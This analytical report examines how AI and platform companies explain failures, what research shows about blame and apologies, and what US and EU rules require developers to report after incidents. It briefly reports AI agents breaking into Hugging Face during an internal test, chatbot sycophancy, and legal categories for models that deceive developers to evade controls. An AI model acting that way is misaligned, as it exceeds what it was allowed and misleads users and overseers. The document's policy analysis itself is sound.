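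Other researchers keep a ranked feed but change what it favours. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent study that used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's feed. Moving the posts affected hostility between the parties. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings against the ordinary feed in a field experiment and reports that polarisation can fall without a loss of engagement. This comparison is useful because a platform could adopt such a ranking, whereas few are likely to abandon ranking.

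None of these experiments can fully capture effects that spread between people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook showed users which of their friends had voted. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among users who saw this and another 280,000 through their friends, so a study of the first group alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect. Rankings may also change what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the 2020 study couldn't detect this because its participants' chronological feeds still contained posts written for a ranked platform.

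A platform can fairly cite the 2020 study as evidence that three months without ranking did little to change its users' politics, but not that years of ranking had no effect on them.

### Teenagers, in 2021 and in court

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on leaked research by Instagram's staff, who had written on one slide that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook, as Meta was then called, replied that the figure described girls who already had such issues. It added that the slide covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that for every problem except body image, more of the girls who struggled with it said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse.

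Facebook's correction about who was in the sample was fair. Its second argument was weaker, because some people still feel worse even if more people feel better. If 40% of lonely girls said Instagram helped and 20% said it hurt, Facebook could report a favourable result even though one in five reported harm.

Facebook also wrote that the research had not measured causal relationships. That is a good reason for caution about the slide, since each girl had to compare her life with how it might have been without the app. But it applies equally to the girls who said the app had helped them, so Facebook couldn't use it to dismiss only the negative answers.

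When these claims reached a jury, the central dispute was whether the platforms had caused the harm. In the first Los Angeles trial, a young woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for damaging her mental health. Meta's lawyers pointed to other sources of distress, including her home life, and YouTube's lawyers denied that she was addicted to YouTube. The jury found against both companies on 25 March 2026 (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)).

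Pointing to other causes is an incomplete defence under Californian law. The state's standard jury instructions require the conduct to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but not the only cause. They also allow a company to argue that the same harm would have happened anyway, but it then needs to show that the plaintiff would have become just as ill without its conduct. A difficult home life doesn't show this by itself, and it might have made her more vulnerable to the apps.

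The plaintiffs in these cases mostly propose another counterfactual, the same platform without certain features. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), two teenagers whose case came to trial in October blamed autoplay and infinite scroll, among other things, for habits they developed after joining most of the platforms at around age nine. A company could test that comparison by removing autoplay and infinite scroll for a random group of new users without changing the posts.

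| 2026 | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March | First Los Angeles trial | Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent and awards $6 million |
| June | Same case | Judge refuses to overturn the verdict |
| July | Same case | Both companies appeal |
| August | Lawsuits by nearly every state and territory | Meta settles for up to $18 billion and agrees to change its apps for teenagers |
| October | Second Los Angeles trial | Meta settles with both teenagers, leaving only Snap as a defendant |
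| October | New Mexico's case over Facebook | Judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion; Meta says it will appeal |

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports the June ruling. Two ABC News articles report the appeals: *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

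The settlements don't establish that the apps caused anyone's illness, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The New Mexico penalty is instead for misleading Facebook users, which the jury found Meta had done 43,899,720 times, on subjects including their data, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*). That is about $570 each time. A state can win such a case by showing that a company's statements were misleading, without working out how users would have fared with another feed.

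The March verdict addresses causation for only one person, so it doesn't conflict with experiments that find no average effect. If one teenager in 20 got worse by a full standard deviation and the other 19 each improved by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, the average change would be zero. A jury can therefore be right about one plaintiff even if most teenagers are unharmed.

### The data an outsider would need

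Testing Meta's account of the Reels error would take fairly little data. Without identifying any users, Meta could publish when the error began and ended, which part of the system failed, how many people saw videos they shouldn't have, and how many views those videos received.

When a company says that harmful content makes up a small share of views, outsiders also need the total number of views and their distribution across users, especially among the 1% who see the most. Separate figures for teenagers, and for recommended posts versus posts from accounts people follow, would show whether the recommender system is responsible. A company could also let independent reviewers relabel a sample. Meta had the accounting firm EY assess its figures for late 2021. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) shows that EY tested whether the company had met criteria set by its own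 management, and such an audit can catch a miscalculation but not a badly chosen measure.

To investigate disputes about cause, researchers would need records of what the system showed a person, which version of the ranking selected it, and which candidate posts were left out. With these records, they could work out what a different ranking would have shown next, but not what the feed would have contained over the following month, because the person would have reacted differently and the system would have learned from those reactions.

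Only an experiment can fill that gap. It should preferably start with new users, before the ranking has influenced whom they follow. A platform could give a random group of new users a chronological feed from their first day and publish the results after a year or two. To measure effects that spread between friends, it would have to assign whole schools or towns to the same type of feed.

Outsiders can do some of this without the company's help. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that volunteers saw in each feed. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* also studies X without internal access, and finds that X's ranking amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values. It suggests that Democrats reply to posts they dislike, and that these replies lead the system to show them more such posts. X could test whether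 replies have this effect by having the ranking ignore them for a random group of users.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request some of the platforms' internal data. A dated list of every significant change to the ranking would be among the most useful items, and it would reveal nothing about any user. With such a list, readers of the 2020 election study could have seen which version of Facebook's feed was compared with the chronological one.

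## What has research found about these statements and their effects?

Researchers know more about how often companies respond to AI failures than about what the responses achieve. In one large collection of incidents, those responsible made a public statement in about half the cases. A study of another collection found very few official accounts, and those accounts said almost nothing about lessons learned. In experiments, people blame one party less when they can blame another, and they think better of a company that blames its users if it also sounds sympathetic. No published experiment seems to have tested whether regulators or jurors change their judgment when told that a human would have done worse.

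### How often do companies respond?

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) on 10 March 2025, along with 4,743 reports about them, mostly news stories. Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to tag reports that contain an official response from the system's developer or deployer. They had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, or 5% of the total.

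Most of these reports didn't meet the database's definition of a response. Richards and colleagues found only five that were official and proactive, but their paper gives the total as 64 in one passage and 163 in another. The total is probably 163, because they also report that 97% of the tagged reports didn't meet the definition, which matches 158 of 163 but not 59 of 64 (92%).

Many of the other tagged reports recorded how victims, campaigners or legislators reacted. An incident in which fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school has 21 tagged responses, including a letter from one parent to the others. Other reports quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator, which often blamed a third party or the user. After a sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer replied that customers "had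 the ability to tailor the sepsis model". This implies an upward counterfactual, that the algorithm would have done better if customers had adjusted it properly.

The official responses included Knightscope's report on its robot, Microsoft's post about Tay, and a statement from Google after its Gemini chatbot generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies said they intended to improve but didn't explain what they were learning or what they would do differently.

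The study's count of five official developer accounts, based on data from March 2025, is too low. Developers had published at least six by then: Knightscope's report, Microsoft's posts on Tay and Bing, Tesla's after Walter Huang's death, and Google's statements on Gemini and AI Overviews. The count includes only responses that the editors found and tagged, since no developer appears to have submitted one itself. The data also predate OpenAI's second post on sycophancy and Anthropic's postmortem on its three bugs, which both explained a good deal about what had gone wrong.

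Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a much broader definition. They studied 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a volunteer-run repository of AI controversies, and grouped what happened after each one under four goals. Acknowledgment makes the harm visible, attribution establishes who is responsible, remedy punishes or compensates, and reform tries to prevent a recurrence.

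| Goal (share of incidents) | What happened | Incidents | Incidents in which AI companies did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment (54%) | Public outcry | 95 | none |
| | Statement by those responsible | 541 | 489 |
| Attribution (47%) | Investigation | 357 | 72 |
| | Legal action | 176 | about 10 |
| Remedy (25%) | Fines, charges or dismissals | 114 | about 12 |
| | Compensation | 65 | 53 |
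| | Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 97 |
| Reform (20%) | Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 39 |
| | Design changed | 112 | 109 |
| | Law or policy changed | 79 | 29 |

Companies made statements in more than four times as many incidents as they changed a design. The statements included apologies, denials and justifications. In one case, Tesla responded to a lawsuit over a crash by releasing vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault.

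The two studies' findings are compatible because Xiao and colleagues count any public statement, including a quotation in a news story, whereas Richards and colleagues count only official accounts that a company volunteered. Companies seem to comment fairly often when asked, but to publish their own accounts much less often.

The shares for remedy and reform depend on how the researchers grouped the actions. In their preprint, Xiao and colleagues reported 15% for remedy and 28% for reform because they classed removals and recalls as reform. The counts for individual actions were the same in both versions.

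GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, produced those counts from the material on each incident. In a check of 200 incidents, its labels matched those of human coders on 87% of the actions. False positives and missed cases partly cancel out in a large count such as the 541 statements, but they could badly distort a small one. If the model wrongly recorded a discontinued product in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 47 reported discontinuations would be false.

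Neither study counted the statements in which developers compared the failure with a worse outcome, called it an edge case or cited a good average record. These framings are easy to find in famous cases, but we don't know how common they are overall.

### What databases built on news leave out

Both collections depend mainly on journalists, who favour surprising or controversial stories. The AIID's reports are almost all in English, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds each. One of these submitters told Richards and colleagues that they stop searching for reports on an incident when new articles add nothing interesting or time runs out.

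A company may have responded to an incident even if the database has no tagged response for it. The 48 incidents with tagged responses have 638 reports in total, or about 13 each, while the rest average between four and five, so editors may have missed responses to less famous failures.

The bias probably makes Xiao and colleagues' figure of 51% too high for AI failures in general. Journalists usually ask a company for comment, so companies are more likely to make a statement about a failure that reaches the news. The researchers' count of design changes may be too low, though, because a company can repair a system without telling anyone.

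Comparisons between groups of incidents are also unreliable. Incidents in which the same organisation developed and deployed the system make up 45% of the AIID but only 33% of those with tagged responses. Richards and colleagues take this as some evidence that having an identifiable culprit doesn't make a response more likely. But only 48 incidents have tagged responses, so 33% is 16 incidents and 45% would be about 22. A gap of six could plausibly be chance. In addition, most of the tags mark something other than a company's response.

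Richards and colleagues tentatively suggest that companies respond more seriously to organisations than to individual users. Their example is Microsoft, which published a blog post after Tay insulted the public but opened a formal inquiry within a month when its AI harmed an organisation. The pattern is plausible, since an organisation has lawyers and may be a business partner, but two cases are too few to establish it.

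### How AI companies write about responsibility

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined how companies write about safety more generally. They collected 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to July 2025 and analysed what the language assumes and leaves out. The companies wrote a lot about responsibility, which they divided among themselves, users, governments and civil society. They were much vaguer about accountability, meaning who must explain a harm after it happens and bear the consequences. Google, for instance, urged governments to be cautious about new liability rules, which "might place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety".

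This resembles the way some incident statements spread the blame, but the study is only indirect evidence about them. De and colleagues searched for documents containing words such as "trust", "harm" and "accountability", and kept 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. Companies writing about future risks have little reason to discuss who pays for a particular accident. A better test would compare a company's general safety posts with what it wrote after its own failures. For OpenAI, the two might differ considerably, because its August 2026 account of the Hugging Face break-in described specific mistakes by its own staff.

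### Do people blame the machine or the human?

Most experiments on this question use vignettes, which are short written stories. Participants read about a crash and rate how much each party is to blame, and the researchers vary a detail such as who was driving.

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 967 trial judges. The judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human driver for an identical accident, and they rated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them. The second result is a problem for companies that use downward counterfactuals, as Waymo did when it argued that its car had hit the girl in Santa Monica more gently than a human would have. If a judge considers an injury worse because a machine caused it, that judge would give Waymo less credit for the milder injury.

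Awad and colleagues (2020) found something close to the opposite for cars that a person and a machine drive together. They surveyed almost 5,000 people, according to *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release on the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. When both drivers made mistakes, people blamed the human more, whether the human was the primary or the secondary driver. The release includes a warning that the public "and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve technology".

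These two results are compatible because Rachlinski and Wistrich compared a machine's accident with a human's, whereas Awad and colleagues had people divide the blame for a single crash. People could hold machines to a higher standard and still blame a human first when one is in the car.

Another study of cars with shared control is harder to reconcile with Awad's. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) reports that participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver. The crashes in the stories may explain part of the difference, since Awad's result applies when both drivers have made a mistake.

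In the experiments reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine, and showed no general bias against either. The third study also found that blaming one party reduced the blame people gave the other.

That last finding is the best evidence that saying another driver caused a crash can work as a defence, at least when that driver clearly broke a rule. Cruise could have benefited from pointing to the Nissan's driver, who hit a pedestrian and fled. Cruise might even have escaped some blame for dragging the pedestrian, which the Nissan's driver did not do. An experiment could test this by asking people to judge the first impact and the dragging separately.

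People's expectations of a machine also seem to matter. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports that one of its scenarios reversed the usual tendency to blame the autonomous vehicle more, depending on how foreseeable the incident was. A company might gain from persuading people that a failure was an unforeseeable edge case. But readers may expect a car with sensors on every side to foresee more than a person could, which would make the claim harder to believe.

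In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants divided blame for collisions with pedestrians among the vehicle's user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on the user and shifted much of it to the manufacturer and government. More severe crashes increased only the government's share.

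People still assign some blame to passengers. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai and colleagues found that people held occupants of driverless cars more responsible than taxi passengers because they expected the occupants to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car. Both results can be true if people blame a robotaxi's passenger less than its maker but more than a passenger in an ordinary taxi.

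These studies suggest that the most effective excuse depends on the product. A company that sells driver-assistance software can point to the driver, as Tesla did after Walter Huang's death. A robotaxi company has no driver to blame, which may be one reason Waymo, Cruise and Zoox have all drawn attention to what somebody outside the car did.

### The driver people imagine

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), Slotkin argues that nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they measure new technology such as self-driving cars against an idealised version of themselves. Slotkin is a neurosurgeon who writes about trust in autonomous systems.

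If Slotkin is right, many readers of Waymo's statement about Santa Monica would have imagined themselves stopping in time. Waymo's claim that a modelled human driver would have hit the girl at 14 mph might have corrected their overconfidence, or they might have dismissed that driver as a bad one the company had invented. The general research on overconfidence that Slotkin cites doesn't show which reaction readers would have.

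He also cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, told him that after the San Francisco power cut the industry had nobody who could credibly tell the public, "This looked awkward, but it was objectively safe." Victor sees this as a problem of interpretation rather than performance. That is only partly fair, because Waymo admitted that its cars had added to the congestion. Researchers could test Victor's idea by showing people videos of the stopped cars with such a statement from Waymo, the same statement from an independent engineer, or no statement.

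In *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, De Freitas (2025) advises companies based on his own research at Harvard Business School. He reports that people tend to blame AI first, that one failure makes them trust other AI systems less, and that they place more blame on companies that overstate what their AI can do. The last finding suggests that Waymo took a risk when it called a collision with a child "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its software. Readers who think this is an exaggeration may blame the company more than if it had given only the speeds.

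### Does blaming the user work?

In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) directly tested company statements that use "mirroring", which means attributing an AI failure to the public's misuse of the technology.

In the first study, 58 American consumers read a newspaper story about a company's faulty chatbot. The story offered arguments for blaming the company, its customers, the chatbot or the developer, and the readers disagreed about who was responsible. In the second study, 586 Americans read about a fictitious airline whose chatbot had failed. Each version of the news story blamed one of the same four parties. The airline then blamed its customers in every version, but in half of the versions it also expressed empathy with those customers. Participants rated the airline's reputation and their own empathy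 towards it on seven-point scales.

| News story blames | Airline's reply | Empathy towards the airline | Airline's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | blames customers | 3.27 | 3.96 |
| Customers | blames customers, with empathy | 3.67 | 4.28 |
| Anyone else | blames customers | 2.48 | 3.46 |
| Anyone else | blames customers, with empathy | 3.67 | 4.29 |

Sympathetic wording improved the airline's reputation by 0.3 points when the news story already blamed the customers, and by 0.8 points when it blamed somebody else. Without that wording, the airline paid a penalty of half a point for contradicting the news. With it, the penalty vanished. (The paper describes its main comparison in one place as the airline against everyone else, but the means it reports compare customers with everyone else.)

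In every version of the experiment by Jimenez Barreto and colleagues, an airline blamed its customers. The results show only that a company that blames its users does better to do so kindly. We can't tell whether the airline would have done better by apologising, admitting a fault or keeping quiet, so the experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that mirroring with empathy can significantly reduce reputational damage.

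The participants also could not find out whether the customers really had misused the chatbot. A real company's explanation may turn out to be false, and the sympathetic wording might then make people angrier. Results for an airline's chatbot also may not carry over to a case involving a death. OpenAI's sympathetic public statement about the Raine case resembles the kind of response the results favor, but they are very weak evidence of how a grieving family or a jury would react to it.

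### Apologies and candour

The evidence on whether candour helps organisations is mixed and comes mostly from outside AI. In the product-harm experiment mentioned earlier, consumers thought better of a company that made the crisis seem less offensive than of one that apologised or promised to correct the problem. Slotkin describes a case from medicine that suggests candour can help. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system stopped its practice of fighting every malpractice claim and began to tell patients about its errors, explain them, and offer compensation when it was at fault. According to a 2010 study he cites, new claims then fell, lawsuits fell further, and the health system resolved both faster.

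The consumers were rating a company they had just read about, while the patients had been hurt and were deciding whether to sue. Playing down a failure might therefore please an AI company's customers but anger the people who were harmed.

The Michigan result also comes from comparing the years before and after the change, so claims might have fallen for other reasons. The health system offered money as well as information, so a developer that published a candid account without compensating anyone might not see the same benefit. Slotkin adds that apologies worked best when patients could see that the hospital had investigated the failure and changed something. If that holds for AI, a developer's account of what it fixed may matter more than its choice of words.

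### Would "a human would have done worse" change a verdict?

In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) expect juries to be harsh on manufacturers despite claims that the cars are safer overall, based on earlier lawsuits over conventional vehicles. Testing this legal prediction would require giving the safety claim to some jurors and withholding it from others.

*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, an experiment that researchers in South Korea completed in March 2026, comes fairly close to testing the effects of these statements. Under the registered plan, 4,200 people act as mock judges in six traffic cases. The cases vary in the type of vehicle, how preventable the accident was and how far the injured person was at fault. Some participants also read about how liability law encourages companies to invest in safety. The plan doesn't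 include a company's claim about what a human driver would have done, though it would be easy to add one.

Even a good vignette study measures only a first impression, because participants spend a few minutes on a story and have nothing at stake. Jurors hear both sides for days or weeks, and an expert witness can point out that Waymo's modelled driver starts at the robotaxi's speed. A regulator can demand the car's logs. First impressions probably matter most in the first days of news coverage. Cruise's false claim that its car had made a complete stop appeared in several early stories, but it didn't help the company once investigators had seen the full video.

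Real cases can't show what effect these statements have. NHTSA opened its investigation of the Santa Monica crash on the same day that Waymo published its statement, so the statement didn't prevent an inquiry. But nobody knows whether NHTSA would have acted differently without it.

An experiment could use the facts of that crash in four versions:

1. The car braked from 17 mph and hit the girl at 6 mph.
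2. The company adds that an attentive human would have hit her at 14 mph.
3. It also explains that this human was already driving at 17 mph when she appeared.
4. An independent engineer adds that a human approaching a little more slowly might have stopped in time.

Comparing the first two versions would show whether the downward counterfactual reduces blame. The third would show whether people discount the claim once they know what it holds fixed, and the fourth whether an upward counterfactual cancels its effect. The researchers could also give everyone the investigators' findings afterwards and see who changes their mind.

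Suppose blame ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, similar to some of the ratings in the airline study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points, the researchers would need about 400 people per version, or 1,600 in all. Recruiting that many judges would be difficult, but a sample as large as the 967 judges Rachlinski and Wistrich tested would be enough for two versions. The second and third versions would be the most useful to compare, because they differ only in whether the company discloses the starting speed.

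## What must developers tell regulators after an incident?

The main reporting rules in the United States and the European Union mostly require developers to report basic facts about what happened, within short deadlines. Few require a cause, and none requires a developer to show how it worked out a comparison like Waymo's in Santa Monica. The reports available to the public generally contain the least information about causes.

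| Duty | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | 106 named companies | A crash with the driving system on | 5 days, or the next month if minor |
| California DMV | Companies with self-driving permits | A collision causing damage, injury or death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days |
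| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | No particular event | Yearly |

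### Crash reports to NHTSA

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021. Its current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect that June and covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed.

A company must report a serious crash on a public road within five calendar days if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A crash is serious if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A self-driving car's crash is also serious if a vehicle was towed away. Companies must report their self-driving cars' other crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage will probably exceed $1,000. They must also report crashes with less damage if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved.

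The five days start when the company has "notice", which can come from a news story or a lawsuit, even one the company hasn't verified. A developer therefore can't delay its report until it has settled on an explanation. Waymo presumably knew on 23 January that its car had hit the girl in Santa Monica. If so, its report was due by 28 January, the day it published its comparison with a human driver.

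The form covers details including the car's movement before the crash, the worst alleged injury, the damage and what data exist. It also includes a narrative, where the company may give a cause. But the order doesn't require the company to provide evidence for that cause, list similar events or explain the method behind any comparison. If the company learns something materially new about the narrative or any of eight other fields, it must file an update the next month.

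A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. It would take nearly 14 years to reach the cap with one missing report and 50 days with 100. Prosecutors can also treat a false report as a crime, as they did with Cruise.

### Three answers that companies may withhold

NHTSA publishes the reports on its website and updates them monthly. A company may ask it to keep three answers confidential as business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions it was built for), and the narrative. In the narrative, the company must bracket the passages it wants hidden. NHTSA considers the other answers the kind of information anyone can get from the police or public crash databases.

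Those three answers are also the most useful for checking an incident statement. The version can show whether a failure happened before or after a repair, which is the main question about Waymo's school bus fix. Readers can use the design domain answer to check whether a failure was an "edge case" in one sense of the term. Cruise left the dragging out of its narrative, and Teoh and colleagues relied on the narratives to decide which crashes to count.

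For months, Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes. Readers could see that a crash had happened and how bad it was, but not Tesla's account of how it happened. They had less information than readers of Waymo's statement, which at least contained a claim that others could dispute.

### Failures without a crash

The order doesn't cover a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus or between cones into a closed lane without hitting anything, or one that blocks a junction during a power cut. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. It relies on complaints and news stories to find such events, and it learned about the school bus in Atlanta from a news story.

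Recall notices provide some of the missing information. When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must describe the defect to NHTSA and give a chronology of the events that led to the decision. NHTSA publishes these notices. Waymo's notices gave the software explanation for the school bus incidents and the dates of the construction-zone entries. But a manufacturer has this duty only once it decides that a defect exists, so the best evidence about earlier failures may not appear until several more have occurred.

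### California's rules for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies with self-driving permits to report, within ten days, any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. Its form covers the vehicles, injuries, weather, road and whether the car was driving itself, with space for a description. The department posts the reports online. Like NHTSA's form, California's doesn't require companies to give a cause, describe earlier events or support any comparison they make. A company that misrepresents what happened can lose its permit, which may threaten a robotaxi business more than a fine would.

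California has been extending its rules beyond collisions. In April 2025 the department proposed requiring reports of system failures, hard braking and cars stuck in the road, which would cover events like the San Francisco power cut. Since July 2026 police officers have also been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. A notice could document that a car illegally passed a school bus even if nobody was hurt, but only if an officer knew about it.

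The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, separately collects regular data on robotaxi services. NHTSA wants a consistent federal system to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws.

### A European duty with almost nobody to bind

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses of AI in hiring, education and policing, to report serious incidents. A serious incident occurs when a system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally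 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

The duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The amendment did not change Article 73's date, but it limits the Act's coverage of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates to those whose design later changes significantly. If we read this literally, a hiring system on sale today is exempt for now, and Article 73 binds almost nobody until the end of 2027.

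Robotaxis are outside Article 73 anyway, because the EU regulates cars under separate legislation. Most chatbots and recommender systems aren't high-risk either.

When the duty applies, it will require more than NHTSA's order does. A provider may file an incomplete report first, but must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that officials may order a recall or withdrawal within seven days of receiving a report, and calls the Commission's draft reporting template extensive.

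The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system as its first aim. A reporting duty that depends on the provider's own judgment about cause does not serve that aim well. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and a nurse gives it. A provider that sincerely blames "user error" might decide there is nothing to report. The word "indirectly" should prevent this, since the recommendation contributed to the harm even if the nurse could have caught it. NHTSA avoids the problem by requiring a report whenever somebody alleges a crash.

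The Act sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for misleading answers to an authority's request, but these fines don't obviously cover a misleading report that the provider had to file unasked. The July amendment partly closes this gap. The EU's AI Office now supervises AI built into the largest platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can fine those providers for breaking any provision of the Act that applies to them. The Act doesn't provide for publishing incident reports.

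### The most demanding form is for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones, to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The fields in the European Commission's reporting template follow a commitment in the EU's code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have done so.

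Under the code, a company must describe the chain of events, the harm, its response and the evidence of how the model was involved. It must provide a root cause analysis that covers the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also report related patterns found in its monitoring, including near misses. Of the incident reports compared here, only this one must include all three of a cause, evidence and earlier similar events.

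The code also balances speed and accuracy sensibly. The first report is due in two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and can be brief. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company can therefore admit on the fifth day that it doesn't know the cause, as long as it keeps reporting.

In an early test of the reporting rules, OpenAI filed a serious incident report in Europe after its July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though lawyers and trainers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the event was reportable but that future ones may not be, while Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report. Both views are plausible because the code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious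 cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, and doesn't mention break-ins. The agents were also taking an internal test, and no customer was using them.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

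OpenAI first explained the incident by saying that its models were "hyperfocused" on a task. The public can't read the company's European report, but if the report follows the template, it should contain a much better test of that explanation than anything OpenAI published in July.

### Frontier models in California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers don't have to explain the cause or list similar past events. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million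 per violation.

The law defines an incident narrowly. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the term covers only events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Adam Raine's death would not qualify. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it could count only under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

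SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Of the laws compared here, SB 53 comes closest to regulating what a developer tells the public, but this ban wouldn't apply to a claim about a flattering chatbot or a deleted cloud environment.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but isn't in force yet. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Failing to report or making false statements will carry a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

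California exempts the incident reports from public records requests and, from 2027, will publish anonymised yearly summaries. A summary could show that loss-of-control incidents had doubled, but it couldn't help anyone check a particular company's explanation.

### Yearly reports from platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year how their services, including their recommender systems, contribute to risks such as harm to children or to public debate. They must reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. They publish the assessment and the audit, but may remove confidential passages from the public versions. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules and 1% for giving officials misleading information.

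The law doesn't require Meta to report an event like the Reels error of February 2025 when it happens. Meta might discuss it in a yearly assessment many months later, in whatever detail it chooses. Platforms must keep the documents supporting their assessments for at least three years, so an official could ask for them.

Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to apply through a national regulator for a platform's internal data to study these risks. A researcher could ask how many views the violent Reels received and whether teenagers saw more of them. The platform can object that releasing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose an alternative. The process is slow, but no other duty described here lets anyone except an official examine the records behind a company's claim.

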